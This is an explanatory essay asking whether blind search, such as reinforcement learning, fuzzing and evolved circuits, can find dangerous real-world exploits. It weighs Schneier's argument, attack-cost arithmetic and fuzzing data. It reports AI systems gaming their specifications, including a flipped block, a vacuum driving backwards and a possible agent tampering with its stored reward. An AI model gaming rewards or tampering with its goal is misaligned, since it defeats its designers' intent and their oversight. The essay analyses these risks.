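# Can search without understanding find dangerous exploits in the real world?

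## The argument, the reply and the cost of a search

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a goal without achieving what its author intended. It turns up wherever people give an automatic process a score to raise and leave it to find its own way of doing so. In *Specification gaming*, a survey from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had collected around 60 examples. Most are harmless and several are funny. Whether they are also a warning depends on how a machine arrives at such results, and on whether the same method would work on banking software, a tax code or laboratory equipment.

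Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely next time. After enough repetitions the agent is often good at a task that nobody explained to it. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

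r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r just received plus the best estimate available in the next state s′, shrunk by a factor γ below one so that distant rewards count for less. Nothing in this rule predicts which state will come next. Researchers therefore call the method model-free. Model-based methods, by contrast, learn a world model, an internal representation that lets an agent predict the results of an action before taking it.

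Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which is easy and also leaves the bottom face high off the table, instead of picking it up and placing it on the blue block, which is fairly hard.

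### The deflationary reading

On the deflationary reading, the result is not very impressive. The designers fixed a set of possible movements and a rule for scoring them, and the algorithm tried movements and kept those that scored well. Flipping the block was one of the possibilities from the start. It was surprising because the designers had overlooked it, and words like "creativity" and "insight" describe viewers' reactions to the video.

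There is a good deal to be said for this. It accounts for the flipped block completely, with nothing left over for insight to explain. Krakovna and colleagues themselves trace such behaviour to a badly specified task and not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. They do speak of ingenuity, but they also admit that they have no objective way to separate the flipped block from move 37, the move with which the program AlphaGo astonished Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol. Someone who prefers to call both of them search can do so. (AlphaGo looked ahead using the exact rules of Go, so its search was hardly a blind one.)

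The reading describes understanding-free search, which proposes candidates by chance or small variation and keeps those that score better, with no prediction of why they work. Even if specification gaming is exactly this, the conclusion that there is little to worry about needs a separate argument that a process without insight could not get past a bank's defenses.

### Why the risk might survive

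Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, is largely an argument against that further claim. Schneier, a security technologist, uses "hack" broadly, for anything that a system allows although its designers neither intended nor anticipated it. Tax avoidance counts as much as breaking into a computer. Put as premises, his argument runs roughly like this:

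1. Nobody can state a goal completely.
2. People fill the gaps with context and goodwill, and an AI system has neither.
3. A system that optimises will take any course the rules permit, if that course scores better.
4. The rules of real institutions and machines permit many courses that defeat their purpose.
5. The people in charge may never notice.

Therefore AI systems will exploit loopholes in the real world, and nobody need have intended it.

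The first two premises are easy to accept. Someone fetching coffee for a colleague does not buy a plantation in Costa Rica or snatch a cup from a stranger, and the colleague does not have to rule these out. Schneier supports the other premises with the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test and to run the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. By Schneier's account, this went on for more than ten years, until scientists at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

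Any engineer who wrote that software would have known it was a cheat, but an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test could produce the same program with no concept of cheating, the law or the people who breathe the exhaust.

Schneier more or less accepts the deflationary reading. Later in the essay he calls the output of neural networks "a kind of sophisticated statistical parroting" and denies that they think in any real way. He argues that the missing understanding is part of the hazard, because knowing that a trick is a cheat is one of the things that keeps people from using it.

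I would be a mistake to let "understanding" do too much work here, though.

A system may not understand norms, such as what counts as cheating and whom it hurts. It may also not understand mechanism, meaning how its target will respond to a given action. The Volkswagen case shows that ignorance of norms does not prevent harmful exploits. It doesn't show whether ignorance of mechanism would, because the engineers knew how a test differs from ordinary driving and what the engine would do in each. Schneier himself writes that hackers of any kind are only as good as their understanding of the system they target, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that any good AI system will naturally find hacks.

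The third premise is the problem, because a loophole can exist and score very well but still be out of reach of any practical search. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, a shorter piece on the same theme, Schneier defends the premise by saying that the rules of the system are an optimiser's only constraints, so if a loophole gives a better score, the optimiser will find it. He is right about the constraints, but they don't guarantee that the search will succeed.

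### What a search needs

Schneier himself supplies the reply. Before an AI system can begin to optimise, he writes, somebody must formalise the rules of its environment, state the goal as something a computer can measure, and provide feedback on how well the system is doing. Go easily meets these conditions but most human affairs do not, which is why most known examples of reward hacking come from simulators, where trials are easy to run and failures do no harm. To invent the curved hockey stick, a machine would need information about the players' physiology and the puck's aerodynamics as well as the rulebook. Schneier concludes that ambiguity is a defence for the near term, and that it will probably fail first in finance, where the rules are already close to algorithms.

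The 2021 requirement for formal rules applies less now than the requirement for feedback, because a system that can read rules as ordinary text does not need anyone to turn them into code.

A few of Schneier's examples come from outside simulators. In 2018 a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. The robot learned on a real floor, but the floor had most of the advantages of a simulator, because a bump does almost no harm and the sensor detects it at once. Schneier also cites recommendation engines, which learn from what users click and watch.

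Krakovna and colleagues argue against dismissing even the purely simulated cases, because designers can make similar mistakes about real systems. One simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because its designers had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. The designers of a real traffic system might wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes. An agent outside a sandbox may also be able to tamper with its own goal, since any reward function is stored on some computer.

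So the real world may well hold more loopholes than a simulator does, but that does not make them easier to find. The sliding robot also shows a difficulty with searching in a simulator, where trials are easy to run, and then acting in the world. The search found a fault in the simulator, and the trick presumably would not have worked for a metal robot.

### Slow feedback

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in fields where errors are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, in large part because testers cannot anticipate every condition a complex model will encounter. Their example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals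 it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. A quick substitute for a real trial can be badly wrong, and a real trial of such a tool has to wait for patients to fall ill.

Narayanan makes the point more generally in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He thinks AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can develop. He treats the consequences of errors as a separate matter from the difficulty of collecting data. A research assistant that drafts a bad report wastes a few minutes, while an agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money. He says that skills carrying over from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view.

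Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for this limit relies partly on regulation and on the caution of people who deploy AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds with a case in which a major website released an untested update of its built-in chatbot to the public, and the chatbot began to call itself "MechaHitler". Cotra objects more broadly that regulation and human preferences will not hold back illegitimate and harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones.

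I think both objections succeed against caution and fail against slowness as such.

When a delay is inherent in the target, it slows careless and careful people alike. A thief can ignore a licensing rule but can't make a tax authority respond to a tax return the same afternoon, or make a patient develop sepsis sooner.

### The arithmetic of trials

How much protection does this give? Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest. The expected number of trials until the first success is 1/p. The chance that n trials all fail is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one success within n trials is

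1 − (1−p)^n.

If each trial has a probability p of one in a million of succeeding, a searcher needs a million trials on average. A million trials give a 63% chance of success, and about three million give 95%. If each trial costs c, the expected total cost is c/p.

Failure may cost more than the price of another try. The bank may close the account, the administrator may block the address, the apparatus may break. Let d be the probability that a failed trial ends the search, and let S be the chance of succeeding before that happens. The first trial succeeds with probability p. With probability (1−p)(1−d) it fails harmlessly and the searcher is back where it began. Hence S = p + (1−p)(1−d)S, which gives

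S = p / (p + (1−p)d).

If p is one in a million and d is one in a thousand, S is about 0.1%. More time or money does not raise S, because a searcher who has lost access cannot use either. For S to reach 50%, d would have to be about as small as p.

Fresh starts improve the chance of success. A thousand searchers, each with a separate account, would together have about a 63% chance, provided that one searcher's failure does not alert the defender to the others. The chance therefore depends heavily on whether the defender learns from failed attempts.

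Feedback makes an even bigger difference. Each byte of a four-byte secret code has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. If the lock shows only whether the whole code is right, random guessing takes about 4.3 billion trials on average. (Keeping a list and never repeating a guess halves this.) If the lock instead checks the bytes from left to right and shows when each one is correct, the searcher needs about 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in all, without knowing any more about codes or locks.

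| | Lock reveals only right or wrong | Lock reveals each correct byte |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials | 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| Time at 1,000 trials a second | 50 days | 1 second |
| Time at one trial a day | 11.8 million years | 2.8 years |
| Chance of success if each failed guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the search | 1 in 4.3 million | 40% |

A search time of fifty days is a weak defence, and so is one of 2.8 years if the prize is large enough. Blind guessing is hopeless only when the trials are also slow or dangerous. In the last row, feedback raises the searcher's chance of success from negligible to fair, because the searcher has to survive about a thousand guesses instead of billions.

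Unlike a simple lock, many real targets have more than one input that works, which raises p. But p is usually unknown in advance, and a feedback signal can reward steps that lead nowhere. So the formulas are useful mainly for showing which quantities to look for.

### Does a successful search need a world model?

A searcher with a world model can avoid most of these drawbacks, because it can predict the results of a million actions and carry out only the most promising one. This raises the question of whether anything that succeeds in a complicated environment must have such a model, in which case search without understanding would be dangerous only in toy environments.

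Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that can look like support for this idea. Their environment has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can eventually reach from every other. The agent sees the state in full, and the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent accepts goals as input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal of depth up to n its chance of success must be at least (1−δ) times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

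|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

A lever that opens a door 30% of the time illustrates the proof. The agent's goal is for the door to open either at most k times in 50 pulls or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these options. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so as k rises its choice switches at around 15, which is 30% of 50. Anyone who watches the choices can work out how often the lever opens the door, so the agent must contain that information.

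The bound tightens as goals get longer. For a transition with probability one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.02 when n is 1,000. The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the transition's probability is one in a thousand and n is 50, the bound allows an error nearly seven times that probability. Richens and colleagues accept that such an agent need not learn low-probability transitions, and an unforeseen loophole may well depend on them.

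The theorem does not cover a search with a single narrow goal, because the proof requires one agent to handle a family of either-or goals. A program that varies its inputs and keeps whatever scores higher does not take goals as input, so it can't be tested with the question about the lever. Richens and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. This second theorem does not settle the matter for narrow searches either, since a single goal can be many steps away.

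Later work has relaxed the conditions but still requires many goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. His result also requires competence at fewer goals, though their number still grows exponentially with depth. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) presents a more local result, in which competence at a small set of goals is enough to establish that an agent knows some transitions, but not that it knows all of them.

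*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a single-goal theorem. It examines when a model-free agent's Q-values determine the environment. One generic goal is enough if the environment is finite and deterministic, but if outcomes are random, the paper's guarantee requires goals that span the whole state space. In experiments with a small grid world called FourRooms, one goal was enough to recover the environment almost perfectly in the deterministic version, four when wind disturbed the agent's movements, and twenty when the agent could be teleported.

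The word "generic" matters because in a maze where the only reward is at the exit, a state's value depends only on its distance from the exit. States at equal distances have the same value, so the Q-values do not show which of them an action leads to. The theorem also assumes accurate Q-values, which a model-free agent usually learns through a great many trials. A narrow search does not need a world model to begin, though it may finish with something like one.

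The theorems therefore do not guarantee that search without understanding will fail, though they do count against applying the deflationary reading to every AI system. An agent that reliably achieves many different long-term goals contains the information needed to predict its environment, but Richens and colleagues stress that they have not shown it uses this information to plan. They add that if an agent cannot feasibly learn a domain's dynamics in advance, it must learn them as it goes, only as fast as it can interact with the world. This constraint is similar to Narayanan's speed limit.

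### What to ask of each case

Whether blind search is dangerous therefore depends heavily on the target. The relevant factors are how much time and money each trial takes, whether the feedback shows progress or only final success, what happens to the searcher after a failed trial, and whether the failure warns the defender.

It also matters where the knowledge is. It may be in the searcher's world model, in a simulator built by someone who understood the real system, or in the feedback, as with the lock that reveals its code byte by byte. A search can involve no understanding even when the people who set it up have supplied a great deal of knowledge.

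Finally, finding a flaw, building an exploit and causing harm are separate stages. If random inputs make a program crash, the crash shows that something is wrong, but turning it into control of the computer may take several more steps, and the program may give no sign that any of them is close. Doing damage then requires access to a machine that runs the program and matters to somebody. Each stage has its own p, d and feedback, so a search that takes little effort at the first stage may be hopeless at the next.

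## Fuzzing: random testing of software

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Miller and colleagues introduced the method around 1990, when they fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026). Nothing in the strings depended on how the programs worked, so this was a clear example of search without understanding. Software developers now use methods derived from it every day.

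So nobody needs to speculate about whether blind search can find real vulnerabilities in software. It has found thousands.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Miller's method was black-box fuzzing. The tester learns nothing from a run except whether the program crashed. Most current fuzzers also measure coverage, meaning which parts of the program's code each input caused to run. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, name AFL++ and libFuzzer as leading examples. The procedure goes roughly like this:

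1. A developer writes a harness, also called a fuzz target, which is a short piece of code that passes an input to the software under test. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on catching backdoors in open-source software, gives the example of libpng, a library for PNG images, whose harness loads and processes whatever image file the fuzzer generates.
2. The fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds. For libpng these might be ordinary PNG files.
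3. It picks one of the saved inputs at random and changes it at random.
4. It runs the harness on the result, while extra instructions inserted into the program record which branches of the code the run takes.
5. If the run reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves the input as a further seed. If not, it throws the input away.
6. If the program crashes, the fuzzer stores the input and reports it. Add-on checks called sanitizers help here by catching memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

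Then the fuzzer goes back to step 3, often thousands of times a second, without ever predicting what an input will do.

Saving the inputs that reach new code makes the search practical. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who works on the statistics of fuzzing, gave a small example in a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, an event on software research. His program checks four characters one after another and crashes only on "bad!". Pure guessing takes about four billion inputs, as with the four-byte code in the previous section. A coverage-guided fuzzer takes about 10,000, because each correct character opens a new branch and the fuzzer saves the input that opened it.

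It needs more guesses than the lock did because it does not know which saved input is the most promising or which character to change. With k saved inputs, a trial makes progress with probability 1/k × 1/4 × 1/256. The four steps together therefore take

1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240

trials on average. Böhme mentions an improved version that favours inputs on rarely visited paths and gets by with about 4,000.

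Böhme also compares blind and guided fuzzing with white-box fuzzing, which analyses the program's code and works out an input for each path through it. This is about as close as software testing comes to search with a world model. In his example, white-box fuzzing needs three inputs on average, and in principle it can prove that no error exists, which random testing never can. But the analysis takes time, while Böhme's machine makes all four billion blind guesses in 6.3 seconds and the 10,000 guided ones in 150 microseconds. He adds that when researchers first compared program analysis with simple random testing decades ago, random testing often found more bugs in a limited time.

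A world model reduces the number of trials needed, which helps little when each trial takes almost no time. How much it helps therefore depends on how fast the target runs. At a thousand runs a second, which is more realistic for a full-sized program, the 10,000 guesses would take ten seconds and the four billion would take 50 days, as with the lock.

### What fuzzing has found

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source software, in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. If it had run at that rate throughout, it would have used about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug. The true figure is probably lower, because new services tend to start smaller. Neither a human tester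 nor a search that took a minute per attempt could try that many inputs.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines had found about 16,000 bugs in Google's Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. The project page for Google's *OSS-Fuzz* service lists over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. Kato and colleagues report that the service covered 1,320 projects by August of that year.

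Shirai and colleagues found, in about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, that the detection rate was high in the early stages because many bugs had been in the code before a project joined the service. Detection then slows. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same team, puts the median rate at about 0.02 bugs per build, or one bug for every fifty times the service compiles and tests a project. At the default of one build a day, that is about one bug every seven weeks.

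Researchers have also fuzzed processors by running generated machine instructions on a chip and looking for incorrect behaviour. *Lost and Found in Speculation* (2024), a paper on hardware vulnerabilities, credits fuzzing with discovering Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors that let one program read another's data. Christopher Domas's program Sandsifter searched Intel-compatible processors and found instructions missing from the manuals. A full scan takes hours to days on the processor itself. Another search, which ran the same instructions on different chips and compared the results, found GhostWrite, a flaw in a RISC-V processor that let ordinary programs write to memory they should not have been able to reach. The comparison matters because a faulty chip usually doesn't crash, so someone has to decide what counts as a wrong result before a search can look for one.

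### What the next bug costs

The natural response to a shortage of new bugs is to buy more machines. Böhme and Falk measured how much that helps. They ran libFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities from a Google test suite. They ran a second fuzzer, AFL, on six more programs for four days at a time, and on one of these for three months. In total, they tested almost 300 programs and, counting repetitions, used over four years of processor time.

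The researchers simulated campaigns on increasing numbers of machines by dividing every time stamp in the recorded campaigns by the number of machines. A bug that one machine found after 512 minutes thus counts as a bug that 512 machines would find after one minute. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so the results are optimistic about how quickly more machines would find bugs.

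Böhme and Falk derived three empirical laws from this. The two that matter most here concern how many bugs a search finds and how fast it finds them, and one deserves rather more trust than the other.

If a fuzzer already finds a bug on one machine, running it on more machines finds the same bug faster, in direct proportion to the number of machines. In the OSS-Fuzz programs, 166 campaigns ended in a crash within five hours and 55 minutes on one machine, and 512 machines would have reached the same number in under a minute. Böhme and Falk calculated the second figure by dividing the time stamps by 512, so it follows from their assumption that the machines share saved inputs more than from a discovery about fuzzers. They also ran a preliminary test with real parallel machines, in which 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their saved inputs scaled little better than 32 black-box ones.

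The law about new bugs is more informative, because the rescaling does not determine how many more discoveries a longer run will make. Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the machines added about the same number of discoveries, whether they counted vulnerabilities, crashes or newly covered code. For vulnerabilities, a straight-line fit of discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines explains more than 97% of the variation. In some programs, adding machines helped less than this. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

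The number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs. If each new bug doubles that number, finding ten more bugs takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many machines, and finding twenty more takes over a million times as many.

The explanation lies in how rare the remaining bugs are. Suppose a program contains several bugs, and a random input triggers bug i with probability p_i. Adding up the chance of at least one success, from the previous section, over all the bugs gives the expected number found after n inputs:

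S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

For each bug, the term in brackets stays close to zero until n approaches 1/p_i, then rises and levels off near one. Böhme and Falk saw much the same pattern in their recorded campaigns, and it is the remaining one of their three laws. If a program has a few common bugs and a long tail of ever rarer ones, each doubling of n makes roughly one more bug likely to be found.

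In an imaginary program, one input in 1,000 triggers the most common bug, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the next, and so on without end. Each machine testing it runs 1,000 inputs a second.

| Bugs found in total | Inputs needed | Time on one machine | Time on 25,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 million | 17 minutes | under a second |
| 21 | 1 billion | 12 days | 41 seconds |
| 31 | 1 trillion | 33 years | 12 hours |
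| 41 | 1 quadrillion | 34,000 years | 16 months |

A large fleet of machines greatly changes the third row, but in 16 months the fleet still finds fewer than four times as many bugs as a single machine finds in 17 minutes.

The evidence that this carries over to real programs has limits. Böhme and Falk ran simulations with a similar spread of probabilities and got curves that look like their data, but they describe the simulations as an exploration, not a proof. The law would fail if all the remaining bugs were equally rare, or if only one were left. Their evidence on vulnerabilities in particular comes from 25 known flaws and at most a 256-fold increase in machines. Most of the data also come from searches that start from scratch, because Böhme and Falk removed the seed files that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs. With those files, the fuzzer often stopped making progress almost at once.

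The law also describes a program that stays the same, but most programs keep changing. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 77% of which came from recent code changes. Developers keep adding bugs that are easy to find, which is a large part of why OSS-Fuzz, running since 2016, still finds them.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, concludes that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is, for practical purposes, unlimited. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Nobody can therefore expect to list all of a program's vulnerabilities. Spring may well be right, but an unlimited supply does not make the vulnerabilities findable. The imaginary program above contains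 infinitely many bugs, and nearly all of them are out of reach for any number of machines that anyone could build.

### The knowledge in the setup

When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter about the results, several recommended improving the fuzzer instead of buying machines. Cornelius Aschermann wrote that better mutations and feedback can cut the cost "by orders of magnitude". His example was a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its target's input format. Such a fuzzer does not waste trials on files the program rejects at the first byte, so it raises p for everything behind that check.

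This is knowledge about the target, and people supply it. They also choose the program, write the harness, collect the seeds and decide which events count as failures. The harness matters most, because the fuzzer cannot test code that the harness never calls. Some of the projects OSS-Fuzz covers have hardly any reported bugs, and Shirai and colleagues think this more likely reflects misconfiguration or an ineffective harness than an absence of bugs. Their earlier paper cites a survey in which fuzzing experts reported trouble configuring, compiling and using fuzzers. The survey concluded that this difficulty keeps ordinary developers away from fuzzing.

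A flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows how much can depend on the harness. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the flaw had probably been there for two decades, and quotes Google as saying that the harnesses written by humans could not have found it. A language model wrote new ones, and the fuzzer then reached the flaw by random mutation as usual. Google also pointed out that running a line of code does not show the line to be free of bugs. The right line may fail only on particular values or in a particular state, and the coverage signal gives no credit for getting closer to those. (Fuzzers also missed an old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which comes up later in connection with language models.)

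Kato and colleagues tested how much a little knowledge about where to look helps fuzzing. They trained a model to estimate the risk that a new vulnerability had entered a project's code on a given day, based on the code changes and the coverage achieved by regular fuzzing. They then simulated several ways of assigning extra fuzzing sessions. A strategy based on the predictions needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability, compared with 172 for a rule of thumb that ignored them. This is a useful improvement, though under the exponential law, doubling efficiency yields roughly one more bug.

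The fuzzer found the OpenSSL flaw by random search, without understanding the code. But the project as a whole did depend on understanding, because something that could read the code first had to build a way for the fuzzer to reach the flaw.

### From a crash to an exploit

A crash may be enough for an attacker who only wants to shut something down. If a blind search finds a message that crashes a server every time, that message is already a complete exploit. Such bugs are common. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs by Ding and colleagues, in which 52% mainly harmed availability, through crashes, timeouts or exhausted memory.

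Stealing data or taking control of a computer is much harder than crashing a program. The OpenSSL flaw let the program write outside the memory set aside for it, which could cause a crash or let an attacker run their own code, according to The Hacker News. To run their own code, an attacker has to control what the program writes and where, and then make the program act on it.

Coverage feedback gives very little help in turning a crash into an exploit. It rewards inputs that reach new code, and a crash that brings an attacker nearer to control looks much like one that does not. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash by default. The fuzzer gets feedback on each correct byte until the program crashes, but after that it has to guess the rest of the exploit all at once. People who build exploits normally get from a crash to control by studying how the program lays out its memory, which requires understanding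 how the program works.

About a quarter of the first 1,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs were potential vulnerabilities, and the proportion is about the same in the totals for 2025. A much smaller share of vulnerabilities leads to an attack. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports an analysis by Google's threat researchers, who saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. This figure covers flaws found by every method and excludes attacks that nobody noticed. It also reflects attackers' demand for exploits as much as the difficulty of creating them, since a criminal with one working way into a company doesn't need others.

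Fuzzing also misses whole classes of flaws that attackers like. If a website checks who a user is but not whether that user may see a certain file, a stranger can download the file without causing a crash that a fuzzer would detect. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Only 8% belonged to the types that fuzzers are good at finding. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count. The limitation itself is not in doubt, though, because finding a flaw like the one in the website requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

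### Attackers and defenders run the same search

Attackers and defenders alike can download fuzzers and open-source software and run the search on their own computers, where a crash does no harm and nobody else learns of it. In the terms of the previous section, the probability d that a failed trial ends the search is therefore zero.

What protects a well-tested program is that the defenders have usually searched first. Böhme and Falk's model makes it possible to estimate how much protection that gives. Suppose the defender runs n random inputs and repairs every bug they reveal, and an attacker then runs m inputs of the same kind. A bug with probability p escapes the defender and falls to the attacker with probability

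(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m].

Added up over all the bugs, this comes to S(n + m) − S(n), which is exactly what the defender would have gained by running m more inputs. If each doubling yields b new bugs, the attacker can expect to find

b × log₂(1 + m/n).

An attacker with as many machines as the defender can therefore expect to find b bugs, even after the defender has fixed everything it found. An attacker with a thousandth as many machines can expect to find about 0.0014b. So the head start protects almost completely against a hobbyist but rather poorly against a government.

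Böhme and Falk are more reassuring about a well-funded attacker. They imagine that Google stops finding bugs on its 25,000 machines, moves to a hundred times as many and finds five more. They put the chance that an attacker with twice as many machines as that finds another bug at about 15% or less. This looks too low under their own law. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, so the attacker should expect at least 0.75 bugs and, by the formula above, about 1.2. The 15% is log 2 / log 100, the share of a hundredfold increase that one doubling covers, and they seem to have left out the multiplication by five.

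The formula also assumes that the program doesn't change while the attacker searches. But new bugs keep appearing, and each is open to attack until the defender's fuzzer finds it. Studies of OSS-Fuzz give different estimates of how long that takes. Kato and colleagues cite a median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its repair, with only about two of those days coming after detection. Ding and colleagues found a median of five days from introduction to detection. If the longer figure is closer to the truth, an attacker who fuzzes each new version intensively has most of a year to find a new bug before the defender does.

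Fixes can help attackers too. OSS-Fuzz keeps its reports private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug, but fixes to open-source software are public and show which few lines were wrong. Palo Alto Networks estimates that organisations take 55 days on average to install a patch. Google's researchers attribute most of the recent growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public. An attacker who works backward from a patch doesn't need blind search, although a defender's blind search may have led to the patch.

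Programs that nobody has fuzzed are much more exposed, because the common bugs are all still present and one machine may find several in an afternoon. Böhme and Falk say that most vulnerabilities in such programs can be found with relatively few resources, and the early rush of bugs when projects join OSS-Fuzz fits this. Google found those bugs first only because it fuzzed the projects before anyone else did.

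An attacker needs a copy of the program, however, and banks do not give out copies of their payment systems. Anyone who fuzzes the live system has to send malformed requests over a network, and the bank's administrators can see them and block the sender. The attacker also cannot measure coverage, because that requires inserting instructions into the program. Without coverage to show which inputs make partial progress, the search in Böhme's small example would take four billion requests to the bank instead of 10,000.

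## Evolution on physical systems: circuits and bacteria

A fuzzer can run thousands of trials a second because its target is a program. Physical objects are slower to test, they break, and copying them costs money. But variation and selection have still solved hard problems in physical systems, without a simulator or any understanding of how the solutions worked. Engineers evolved electronic circuits this way in the 1990s, as a curiosity. Bacteria evolve this way all the time, and many have become resistant to antibiotics, one of medicine's main defences.

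### A circuit that nobody designed

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first attempt to evolve a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a ten-by-ten-cell corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to, so there were 2^1800 possible circuits, a number with 542 digits.

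The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. This is trivial with a clock, or with a few external components to act as a timer, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task would be impossible. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, and the waves the circuit had to time were roughly 100,000 times as long.

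Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which works like this:

1. A computer generates 50 random strings.
2. It loads each string onto the chip and plays ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. During each burst it measures the output voltage.
3. It gives the circuit a score, called its fitness.
4. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 are offspring of the current strings, with the better ones getting more offspring. Most offspring combine two parents, and each has 2.7 random changes on average.

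Then the computer goes back to step 2 with the new strings. If v is the total output voltage over one burst, the score is

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ v(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ v(10 kHz) |,

where each sum covers the five bursts at that frequency. A circuit therefore scores well if its output differs a lot between the two tones. The vertical bars mean that it doesn't matter which tone gets the high voltage. Thompson left this open on purpose, because the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find.

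The constants k₁ and k₂ have to differ slightly. When they were equal, a quirk of the measurement gave some points to useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output, and the search got stuck on them. This is specification gaming on a very small scale. Thompson fixed it by calibrating the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

He had also tried a simpler score, which only measured whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 0 from a digital 1, but those experiments failed. The successful score rose with even very small improvements, much like the lock in the first section that reveals each correct byte.

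None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit more or less copied its input, and by generation 1,100 it handled the lower tone almost perfectly. The last faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at about 5,000.

That makes about 250,000 trials. At five seconds each, they take 14.5 days, which fits Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment. He was working on something else at the time and says that the experiment took up no human time. The number of possible arrangements of the cells has 542 digits, so 250,000 trials cover almost none of them. They were enough because the feedback was graded and a failed trial took only five seconds, with no risk of damaging the chip.

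### Cells connected to nothing

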